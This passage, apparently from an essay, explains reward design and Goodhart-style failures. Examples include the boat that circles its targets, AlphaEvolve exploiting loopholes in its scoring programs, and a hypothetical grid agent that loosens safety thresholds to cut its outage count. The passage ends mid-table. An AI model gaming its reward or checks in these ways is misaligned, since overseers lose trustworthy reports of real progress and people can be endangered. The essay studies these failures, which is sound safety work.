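These assumptions may not fit a fitness assistant at first. For someone who rarely leaves the sofa, a daily walk probably improves sleep, mood, joints and heart rate together, including attributes that nobody listed. Competition begins later, when more training means less recovery or less time with family. The theorem doesn't establish how soon that happens, and it assumes an agent that keeps optimizing indefinitely. But in this model the loss occurs even when every attribute in the reward is a result that instruments measure without error, so basing the reward on observed results doesn't protect the attributes it leaves out.

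### Rewarding the end instead of the means

The best reply to the objection is that saying what to achieve is easier than saying how. Long before the debate, in the 1998 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto warned designers against using the reward to teach the agent how to do its task. An agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without reaching the real goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) retells the best-known example, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps as quickly as possible, so they gave it points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing a lap. In an older experiment, an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and learned to ride around it indefinitely.

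Both designers had based part of the reward on their own theory of how to succeed. A reward for finishing the race would have required less knowledge of racing and left no such loop to exploit. So the reply is correct that rewarding a result can spare the designer some difficult choices.

The boat also counts against Silver and Sutton's argument. Its reward was grounded, because hitting a target is an observed result. But an observed result can be either a means or an end, and someone has to judge which it is.

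Marklund and colleagues show how much can depend on this. They call what a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and what the person wants because it leads there an instrumental goal. Their example has only three situations:

- In the common situation the agent earns 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the instrumental goal the true reward is −1, a small price for getting closer. The agent can stay there or move on.
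- At the terminal goal the agent earns a large reward M, and then returns to the common situation.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common situation and one step at each goal, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designer sees the halfway point as progress and gives the agent 5 points there instead of −1. Moving on now earns 105 points every 102 steps, or 1.03 a step, while staying at the halfway point earns 5 points a step. The agent therefore stays, and by the true reward it earns −1 a step for ever, which is the worst possible result. In this case, any halfway reward above about 1 point would make the agent stay, even though reaching the end is worth 100.

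Their general definition blends the true reward r with the value function V. A proxy r̂ confuses the two if, apart from scale,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They prove that however small a minimum one sets for β, the agent with the highest proxy reward earns −1 a step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

Two features of the example make this possible. The agent can't visit the truly rewarding situation often, and it can return without limit to a promising situation that is worth much less than average. Exams and cures have the first feature, since a student passes an exam once and a cured patient leaves treatment. Marklund and colleagues imagine an automated therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and then for gradually longer periods. An automated therapist rewarded for each short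 success might keep prompting short successes and never cure anybody, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward.

The theorem covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real cases. But something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its reward model, which researchers had fitted to human feedback, rewarded situations where success looked near, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

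That episode supports Silver and Sutton's complaint about expert ratings. When people choose between two short clips of behaviour, they consider what each is likely to lead to, so their choices reflect value as well as reward. The usual fitting method treats the choices as if they reflected reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, then with enough data the fitted reward equals the value function up to a constant. Designers who rely on advance ratings therefore tend to reward means as if they were ends, and waiting for the exam result avoids that particular mistake.

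Rewarding only the end has a drawback, because an agent that rarely earns any reward learns slowly. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a partial solution in 1999. The designer gives every situation a score Φ for how promising it looks, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ equal to 1, a rise in promise adds points and an equal fall subtracts the same number, so a boat that circles back to where it started gets no net bonus. Bonuses of this form can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Even if the designer's theory of racing is wrong, they won't lead the agent to prefer circles to laps.

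Silver and Sutton's fitness reward doesn't fully follow Sutton's advice. Most people walk to become healthier, not for the steps themselves, and a low resting heart rate is also mostly a sign of health. An assistant rewarded for steps could keep a user walking in small circles around the kitchen, as the boat circled its targets. Rewarding health itself would be better, but no sensor measures it as a single number, and any formula for it would again need weights.

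### Writing the reward before any trials

If the weights have to come from somebody's judgement, designers can at least collect that judgement carefully. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that produces a complete reward function before the agent has done anything.

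EARS first has two language models decide what to measure through a structured conversation. One plays someone with a stake in the task, and the other plays a facilitator. They list the objectives people might have, keep those they can measure with the available data, and write a short program for each. For a pandemic, the programs might measure the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The models also guess the range of values each measure could take.

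To find the weights, the method generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing values at random from those ranges, and the user picks the better of two. The two differ in at most two measures, which should make them easier to compare. Each answer rules out some weights. In the fitness example, with the other weights fixed at 1, a user who prefers plan A to plan B values an hour of sleep at less than 7.8 points. EARS selects pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate weights, so that each answer narrows them down as much as possible.

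Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of lockdown policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Each simulation came with two reward functions that earlier researchers had written, and the test was to recover each from a description or from answers to comparison questions. The score measures how closely the recovered reward's ranking of 500 courses of events matches the original's. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

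One insulin reward gave priority to the patient's health risks. When the researchers asked a language model to write a reward function for the task without describing these priorities, the function scored 0.16. With a realistic description of what the designer wanted, the score was 0.27, and with a very detailed description, prepared by a model that had seen the original code, it was 0.21. EARS used the same descriptions to answer its own comparison questions, and scored 0.85 with the realistic one and 0.84 with the detailed one. At 0.27, the two rewards agree on the order of just under two thirds of all pairs, and at 0.85 they agree on more than nine in ten.

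So much of the difficulty is in turning a known preference into numbers, and many small comparisons do this better than one attempt at a formula. EARS also needed no more answers from the judge than methods that showed the judge real sequences of events. That is useful for insulin dosing, where collecting real examples of bad doses would endanger patients.

The method did less well elsewhere, scoring only 0.32 on one of the lockdown rewards and 0.20 on one of the traffic rewards, even with the detailed description. Formulas and language models answered all the questions, so nobody knows yet whether people can sensibly compare invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. The researchers tested only how the recovered rewards rank events, without training an agent on them. An agent might find behaviour missing from the 500 examples.

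EARS cannot choose between the two insulin rewards either. The second gave priority to the cost of treatment and the risk of death. Both applied to the same simulated patient and the same readings, and EARS could recover either one, depending on whose preferences it received. Those preferences are also judgements made before the results are known, although they concern outcomes rather than actions. If the opening conversation never mentions injuries, or no sensor records them, no number of comparisons will give them a weight.

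### Choices spared and choices left

The objection is right that choices return, but fewer of them return than its critics suggest. For the fitness assistant, the division looks like this:

| Choice | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which exercises lower this user's heart rate | Results: the assistant can try several |
| Whether to praise, remind or leave the user alone | Results, once the designer has fixed the goal |
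| How much an hour of sleep adds to length of life | Results, given enough people and years |
| Whether a longer life matters more than feeling rested now | The user's judgement |
| Which harms belong in the reward | Judgement, though results can reveal harms that someone thought to look for |
| How to weigh the user's gains against costs to the family | The judgement of everyone affected |

The first three rows concern means, which the designer no longer has to guess. In the remaining rows, a designer who uses a measured reward still has to make roughly the same judgement as an expert rater, but the result is better because the judgement is explicit. A user can read that an hour of sleep earns 4 points and disagree, whereas a rater may never state their reasons for preferring one training plan.

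The designer's remaining work therefore depends on how many goals compete. Chess has only one, so the objection has almost no force there. It is only slightly stronger for a laboratory seeking a material to carry a known load, provided the laboratory also considers price and toxicity. Silver and Sutton's climate agent also has a single measurement, carbon dioxide, but closing every power station and factory would reduce it. Before accepting such a simple reward, a designer should list what the agent could sacrifice to increase it and consult the people who would bear the loss.

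## Turning a chosen result into a measurement

Suppose a designer and a student agree that only one result counts, learning Spanish, so they have no weights to argue about. The agent's reward still has to be a number, and before an exam can supply one, the designer has five things to decide:

- The definition: learning Spanish could mean holding a conversation, reading novels or writing business letters.
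- The instrument: a multiple-choice paper and a conversation with an examiner may rank the same students differently.
- The population: the average could cover everyone who enrolled, everyone who finished, or only those who started as beginners.
- The date: an exam on the last day of the course rewards cramming more than an exam six months later.
- The missing data: some students never sit the exam, and the designer has to give them a mark or leave them out.

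A short definition can contain several of these decisions. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

A measurement can be wrong because of the dates it covers, even when every figure in it is correct. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month period counted from the date the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

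Missing data can change which course of action looks best. Suppose the tutoring agent tries a gentle course and an intensive one, with 100 students on each:

| | Gentle course | Intensive course |
|---|---|---|
| Students who sit the exam | 90 | 60 |
| Average mark, leaving absentees out | 66 | 75 |
| Average mark, counting absentees as 0 | 59.4 | 45 |
| Average mark, counting absentees as 55 | 64.9 | 67 |

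The courses tie if the absentees would have averaged 48 on the exam. The existing results can't show this, because the absentees didn't take it. The designer could find out by tracing a random sample of them and paying them to sit the exam. Observation can therefore answer even this question, but only after someone decides to collect the data. Until then, a rule that leaves absentees out rewards the agent for driving weak students away.

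### Does the exam measure Spanish?

Social scientists call a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as fluency, a construct. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach brought this idea into computing because they thought researchers there tended to confuse constructs with their measures. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems still pay limited attention to construct validity.

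A measure also needs reliability, which means that it gives similar readings when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate measurement error with a person's height. Each reading ĥₙ is the true height h plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. But if the person wears 3 cm heels every time, the mean of a thousand readings will still be 3 cm too high. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. A learning agent in effect averages over many trials, so random errors in the exam slow its learning, but a systematic error makes it learn the wrong thing however many students it has.

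Unreliable measures can still do serious damage when there are few readings. Many American school districts rate teachers with formulas based on changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. For the Spanish exam, a designer could check them with these questions:

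| Aspect | Question about the exam |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the marks look plausible, with fluent speakers near the top? |
| Content validity | Does the exam cover everything that counts as Spanish here, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the marks agree with those from a well-tested Spanish exam? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the marks partly reflect something else, such as skill at multiple-choice papers? |
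| Predictive validity | Do students with high marks cope better in a Madrid restaurant? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the marks support well-founded beliefs, such as that living in Spain helps? |
| Consequences | What happens to students and teaching once people use the marks? |

The designer can answer most of these questions with data, for example by sending students to restaurants and counting how many get the lunch they wanted. Content validity is different because it depends on how learning Spanish is defined. If one student wants to chat with relatives and another wants to read Cervantes, they disagree about that definition, and exam data can't settle the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach treat such disputes as disputes about values and warn against conducting them as if they were about mathematics.

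Agreement between measures can also mislead. Two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, though both miss the same crimes. Two multiple-choice Spanish exams may rank students almost identically, though neither tests speaking.

Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree, so the practical question is whether the exam is good enough for its use. A school may accept a fairly crude exam for sorting new students into classes, since a teacher can move anyone placed in the wrong one, but an agent that adjusts every lesson to raise the mark needs a better exam.

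### When the result comes too late

Silver and Sutton note that a single step may be "detrimental in the short term" but still contribute to success. A month of pronunciation drills might make a student hesitant at first but much easier to understand a year later. Measuring early would penalise the drills, while waiting a year would give the agent little to learn from in the meantime.

The usual compromise is a surrogate measure, an early reading that stands in for a later result. Weekly vocabulary quizzes could stand in for the final exam. Doctors use surrogates too, because a drug may lower blood pressure within weeks while its effect on deaths takes years to appear. People normally choose a surrogate because it predicts the final result, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that prediction alone isn't enough.

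Some survivors of heart attacks have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, but in the 1980s nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. According to the design summary in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. The trial worked as follows:

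1. The centres recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour after a heart attack, with mild symptoms or none.
2. Doctors gave them one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used portable heart recorders to see whether the extra beats stopped.
3. Only patients who responded continued. By the end of March 1989 this was 1,727 of 2,309, or 75%.
4. The researchers assigned them at random to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which.

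*Preliminary report* (1989), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, both of which the drugs should have prevented, were together 3.6 times as common with the drugs.

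The researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). After one year, 90% of patients on the drugs and 95% of those on placebo were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The trial of moricizine continued until August 1991, when it also ended early because of excess deaths.

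An agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have earned full reward at the outset for all 730 patients who continued taking encainide or flecainide, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug. The recorders worked properly, and the extra beats were a warning sign.

A warning sign can make a bad target for two reasons. A damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, so removing the beats would leave the damage untouched. A drug may also affect survival in ways the warning sign doesn't reflect. The first reason alone would have left the two death rates equal. Since the death rate with the drugs was more than double the rate without them, the drugs must also have done harm, and the investigators could not explain how.

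Measuring deaths instead of heartbeats would not have revealed the drugs' harm without the placebo group. More than 92% of the patients on the drugs survived the period, which might have looked like a success if nobody had known that 97% survived on placebo. A single doctor could not have noticed the difference either, because the expected number of deaths among 20 such patients was 0.6 on placebo and 1.5 on the drugs. So a designer who rewards an agent for survival also has to decide what to compare the survival rate with, and collect enough cases to detect a difference.

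A designer can still use a surrogate for frequent feedback and occasionally check it against the final result, as this trial did. But such a check covers only the treatments and patients tested. *Preliminary report* left open whether its findings held for other kinds of patient. An agent that keeps inventing treatments will keep creating cases in which nobody has checked the surrogate.

### Translating a question for a proof checker

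Formal proof avoids nearly all of these difficulties. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write statements and proofs in a form a computer can process, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. The result comes quickly, and there are no patients or absent students to complicate it.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, was trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It received a reward of −1 for each step of a proof, so that it would prefer short proofs. Even with Lean checking the proofs, the designers had to define "short". When a proof splits into separate parts, they count only the longest part. Suppose one proof splits into two parts of five steps each, and another into parts of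 seven steps and one. Leaving aside the step that splits them, the first scores −5 and the second −7. If the designers had added up the parts, the second would have scored higher, with −8 against −10. Lean accepts both proofs, and the designers chose their rule partly because it encourages the agent to split problems evenly.

A larger difficulty is that mathematicians write most problems in ordinary language. For training, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. In a test on 50 representative Olympiad problems, a panel of Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

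The researchers kept the mistranslated problems. A wrong translation is still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove it. The training system chose at random which of the two AlphaProof would attempt, and dropped a statement once AlphaProof had disproved it. Mistranslations used some computing time but didn't make the reward wrong, because the purpose of training was to get better at proving things and almost any problem would serve.

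A person who wants an answer to a particular question, however, also depends on how the question is translated into Lean. For example, "a − b is never negative" is false for whole numbers in general. But Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. A translator who declares a and b to be natural numbers turns the false claim into a true one, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it.

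Hubert and colleagues found such errors in miniF2F, a widely used test set of competition problems. Some statements were false, and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. If a problem mistakenly assumes that x is both greater than 2 and less than 1, Lean will accept a proof that x equals 7.

For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, though they could not translate one combinatorics problem on the first day. AlphaProof proved three of the five. Two mathematicians judged its proofs by the official rules and gave all three full points. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also translated those three problems correctly.

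Lean can also help check translations. While training the translator, the researchers used a weaker version of AlphaProof to try to prove that each new translation was equivalent to an expert's translation of the same problem. A successful proof guaranteed that the two were equivalent. But this only works for problems that an expert has already translated, and somebody has to trust the expert's version.

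### Loopholes in a scoring program

Many mathematical problems involve finding the best example of something, such as the densest packing of circles in a square, and a program can often score the candidates. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, works on such problems. A language model rewrites pieces of code, a scoring program runs each version, and the better ones become the basis for the next round. The user typically supplies the scoring program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from trying the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

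They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One source of loopholes was a condition that should hold everywhere but that the program checked only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

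is exactly zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. In other cases AlphaEvolve took advantage of unreliable answers from a cheap language model. The search could also drift towards trivial solutions, which the researchers had to design the scoring to avoid.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes "meaningless progress", in which the score rises for no useful reason. For instance, a candidate program might return an unexpected type of data that causes the scoring program to award a high score. This can happen even though, according to the study, AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring program.

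The two papers give different impressions of how hard it is to write a good scorer. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both may be right, since writing down constraints you have in mind is much quicker than finding those you have taken for granted. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

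Researchers sometimes deliberately choose a score that differs from the goal. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, would have given no credit for a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which gave the search a direction and worked better. This surrogate was safer than the heart recordings because anyone can check at the end whether the cylinders touch.

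A precise final check can also make up for a rough score during the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a tighter bound on how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers slightly. To make sure the new bound did not depend on rounding errors, the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding any remaining quantities in the safe direction.

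Georgiev and colleagues went further with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They looked for small ones in number systems built from prime numbers, and scored each construction by its average size over many primes. A good score on those primes doesn't prove anything about other primes. For one construction, a second AI system wrote a general proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

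A Lean proof shows that an agent's construction has the stated size for every prime it covers. It doesn't show that the formal definition of a Kakeya set is the one mathematicians intended, or that a small set was the right thing to look for. In mathematics, a person can often judge whether the stated result is the right one by reading a few lines of definitions, which is far easier than checking the proof. The designer of a Spanish tutor has no such definition to read and has to find out from students whether those with high marks can hold a conversation.

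## How much optimisation a measured reward can bear

Suppose the designer of the Spanish tutor checks and finds that students with higher marks usually hold better conversations. The exam then ranks ordinary lessons well. But the agent tries thousands of lessons and keeps the ones with the highest marks, and a lesson can earn high marks by teaching Spanish or by suiting the exam's flaws. How hard the agent can search before it mostly selects lessons that suit the flaws depends largely on how big the exam's errors can get and which lessons they affect.

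### The best of a thousand lessons

Give each lesson a true value V, and let the exam report a score

U = V + X

where X is the measurement error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have variance 2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring lesson has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and X contribute equally to the variance, so on average each supplies half of that score. The winning lesson's expected true value is therefore about 2.3.

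The winning lesson scores 4.6 on the exam but is worth only 2.3, even though the exam's errors average to zero over all lessons. It is still far better than the average lesson, which is worth 0. With a perfect exam, the winning lesson would have been worth 3.2.

Searching through more lessons widens the gap between score and true value, but it still finds better lessons. The top-scoring lesson out of a million gets about 6.9 and has a true value of 3.4. A noisier exam makes the search less useful but not harmful. If the error has variance 9, the top-scoring lesson out of 1,000 gets about 10.2 and has a true value of 1.0. If all errors behaved like this, a designer could let the agent search without limit.

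### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so it produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error can remove all the gain from searching. In one of their models, the agent accepts any option that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option picked at random. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does.

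Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, while true values stay normal. An ordinary lesson reaches a score of 100 if its error is about 100, which happens once in 10,000 lessons. A lesson with a true value near 100 practically never occurs. So almost every lesson that scores 100 is an ordinary lesson with a huge error. The table shows the average true value of the lessons an agent accepts as it becomes choosier:

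| Share of lessons accepted | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Top 5% | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps nearly as much as it does with normal error, and stricter selection then undoes the gain.

A heart-rate monitor that misreads by a few beats probably has light-tailed error, but a sales database may not, because a misplaced decimal point can multiply an order by a thousand. The designer can cap the reward to limit the effect of any single error, but the cap also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives the agent no reason to treat a ruinous day as worse than a bad one.

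Language-model training usually relies on a different safeguard, a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The model learns to maximise

E[U] − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the heavy-tailed error above, the original model gives an answer with an error over 1,000 once in a million times. Raising that to once in a thousand adds about 2 points to the average reward, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Raising the chance of errors over a million to one in a million adds the same 2 points at a divergence of about 0.00001. A model can therefore earn any average reward while staying as close to the original as the designer likes, and be no more useful. The theorem shows that such models exist, although training may not find them.

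Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a chat model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails. This is puzzling because earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimising a reward model too far makes the true results worse.

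Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that the error depends on the true value. In their counterexample, true values are normally distributed, options with a value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other options are scored perfectly. The measure is unbiased at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. But to score 10 without error, an option must have a true value ten standard deviations above average, whereas a middling option needs an error of about five standard deviations. High scorers therefore come almost entirely from the middling group, and their average value can't rise above about 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but by this arithmetic it is 1, because the best middling options need the smallest errors. An exam that marks conversation lessons accurately and phrase drills erratically would have this problem, and searching harder for high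 scores would return more drills.

### How much a designer has to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy drop the assumption that the reward is the true value plus an error. They calculate instead how much a designer has to convey about their preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise the reward. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on the outcome, however the agent reached it. An outcome here is a whole course of events, such as a year in the life of an electricity grid. The theorem uses these quantities:

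- The true reward r*(o), between −1 and 1, is how good outcome o is for the designer.
- The proxy r̂(o) is what the agent maximises. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a plan chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
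- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Its standard deviation is σ̄.
- The safety threshold V† is a level between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Performance below it counts as a catastrophe.
- The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome.

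The agent knows exactly how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀, because a highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

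where

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The mutual information I between the true reward and the proxy is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. If the designer describes their preferences in a k-bit message, I can't exceed k for a proxy built from that message.

Take a threshold of 0.5 and suppose the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

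The proxy needs at least 23 bits if the most attainable outcome has attainability 0.1, and at least 2.3 million bits if that attainability is one in a million.

The researchers explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The proof runs as follows:

1. Each outcome is safe with a small probability, say 0.01, independently of the others.
2. Deal the outcomes at random into 1/p groups. With p at 0.1, there are ten groups.
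3. The environment picks one group at random, and only outcomes in that group are attainable. The designer does not know which group it will be.
4. The agent brings about the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.
5. To reach a 50% chance of safety, the proxy's favourites therefore have to be safe in half the groups on average.
6. Moving one group's favourite from a 1% to a 50% chance of being safe takes at least 2.33 bits about that group, and because the outcomes are independent, those bits don't help with any other group.

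Ten groups at 2.33 bits each total about 23 bits. Designers can't be sure which outcomes will be attainable, so describing one good outcome isn't enough. They have to supply a contingency plan, which gets longer as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable.

A file of 2.3 million bits takes up about 290 kilobytes, less than most photographs. But a person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks too high, because D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out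 takes about 20 bits, and it would take terabytes only if the share of safe outcomes were a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point.

### Why measuring the result doesn't help

The proof does not depend on how the designer produced the proxy, as long as the proxy scores outcomes. It could be a formula applied to heart-rate readings, a count of passed tests, or a reward model fitted to people's choices.

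Sensor readings don't supply the missing bits either. As with the two fitness plans, more readings can't determine the weights, so only the designer's choice of sensors and weights counts towards the total. If the fitness reward uses three sensors from a list of a thousand, each with a 32-bit weight, the whole formula conveys at most about 126 bits. With D at 2.33, that could be enough only if some outcome has an attainability above about 1 in 54.

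The researchers illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, and whose reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can reduce the number of outages by loosening the thresholds. The count would still be accurate, but a catastrophic blackout would be more likely. They attribute the danger to the agent's competence, because an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one software change accepted.

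A designer who sees the loosened thresholds can change the reward to forbid that trick, and the researchers accept that any failure someone has identified can be forbidden in the same way. But they claim there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

The least plausible assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated. It implies that a designer who dislikes a blackout on Monday has conveyed nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members are all equally good, and only the rewards of different groups are unrelated. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

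The researchers argue that grouping outcomes barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If every member of a group is attainable exactly when the others are, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them. This doesn't hold for broad groups. An agent could almost never produce one exact year of grid records, yet it could usually produce some year without a blackout. If that group had an attainability of 0.9, the bound would fall to 2.6 bits. But years without a blackout are not all equally good, since in some of them the agent removed the safety margins and got lucky. The number of bits a designer needs therefore depends on how finely their preferences divide up the possible outcomes, which the researchers don't estimate for any real task.

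The theorem also requires that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable. People's tastes developed in the world they live in, and much of what they value, such as company and working lights, is attainable there. That connection should reduce the number of bits needed, but it may weaken for an agent that can produce situations nobody has experienced.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact maximum. In practice, developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. The theorem further assumes that the reward is fixed at the start, so it does not cover a designer who keeps correcting it. It also does not cover rewards that score actions directly, such as an overseer's approval of each step.

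### Why a little optimisation still helps

The same researchers prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent with a KL penalty like the one used for language models. It starts from a spread of plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing, and shifts towards plans with a higher proxy reward:

P(plan) ∝ P₀(plan) × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

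P₀ is the starting probability, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the reward, and as λ grows it approaches the perfect optimiser. According to the theorem, if the starting plans sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀.

For the proof, the researchers build a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. Even a very noisy proxy scores better plans higher on average, so true value starts to rise as soon as λ increases.

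The gain can be lost again, as a small example shows. Suppose that of every 1,000 plans available to a fitness assistant, 899 do nothing, 100 are good exercise routines whose measured reward and true value are both 1, and one gives the user an unnecessary drug that slows the heart. The drug plan has a measured reward of 3 but a true value of −1.

| λ | Chance of choosing the drug | Average measured reward | Average true value |
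|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
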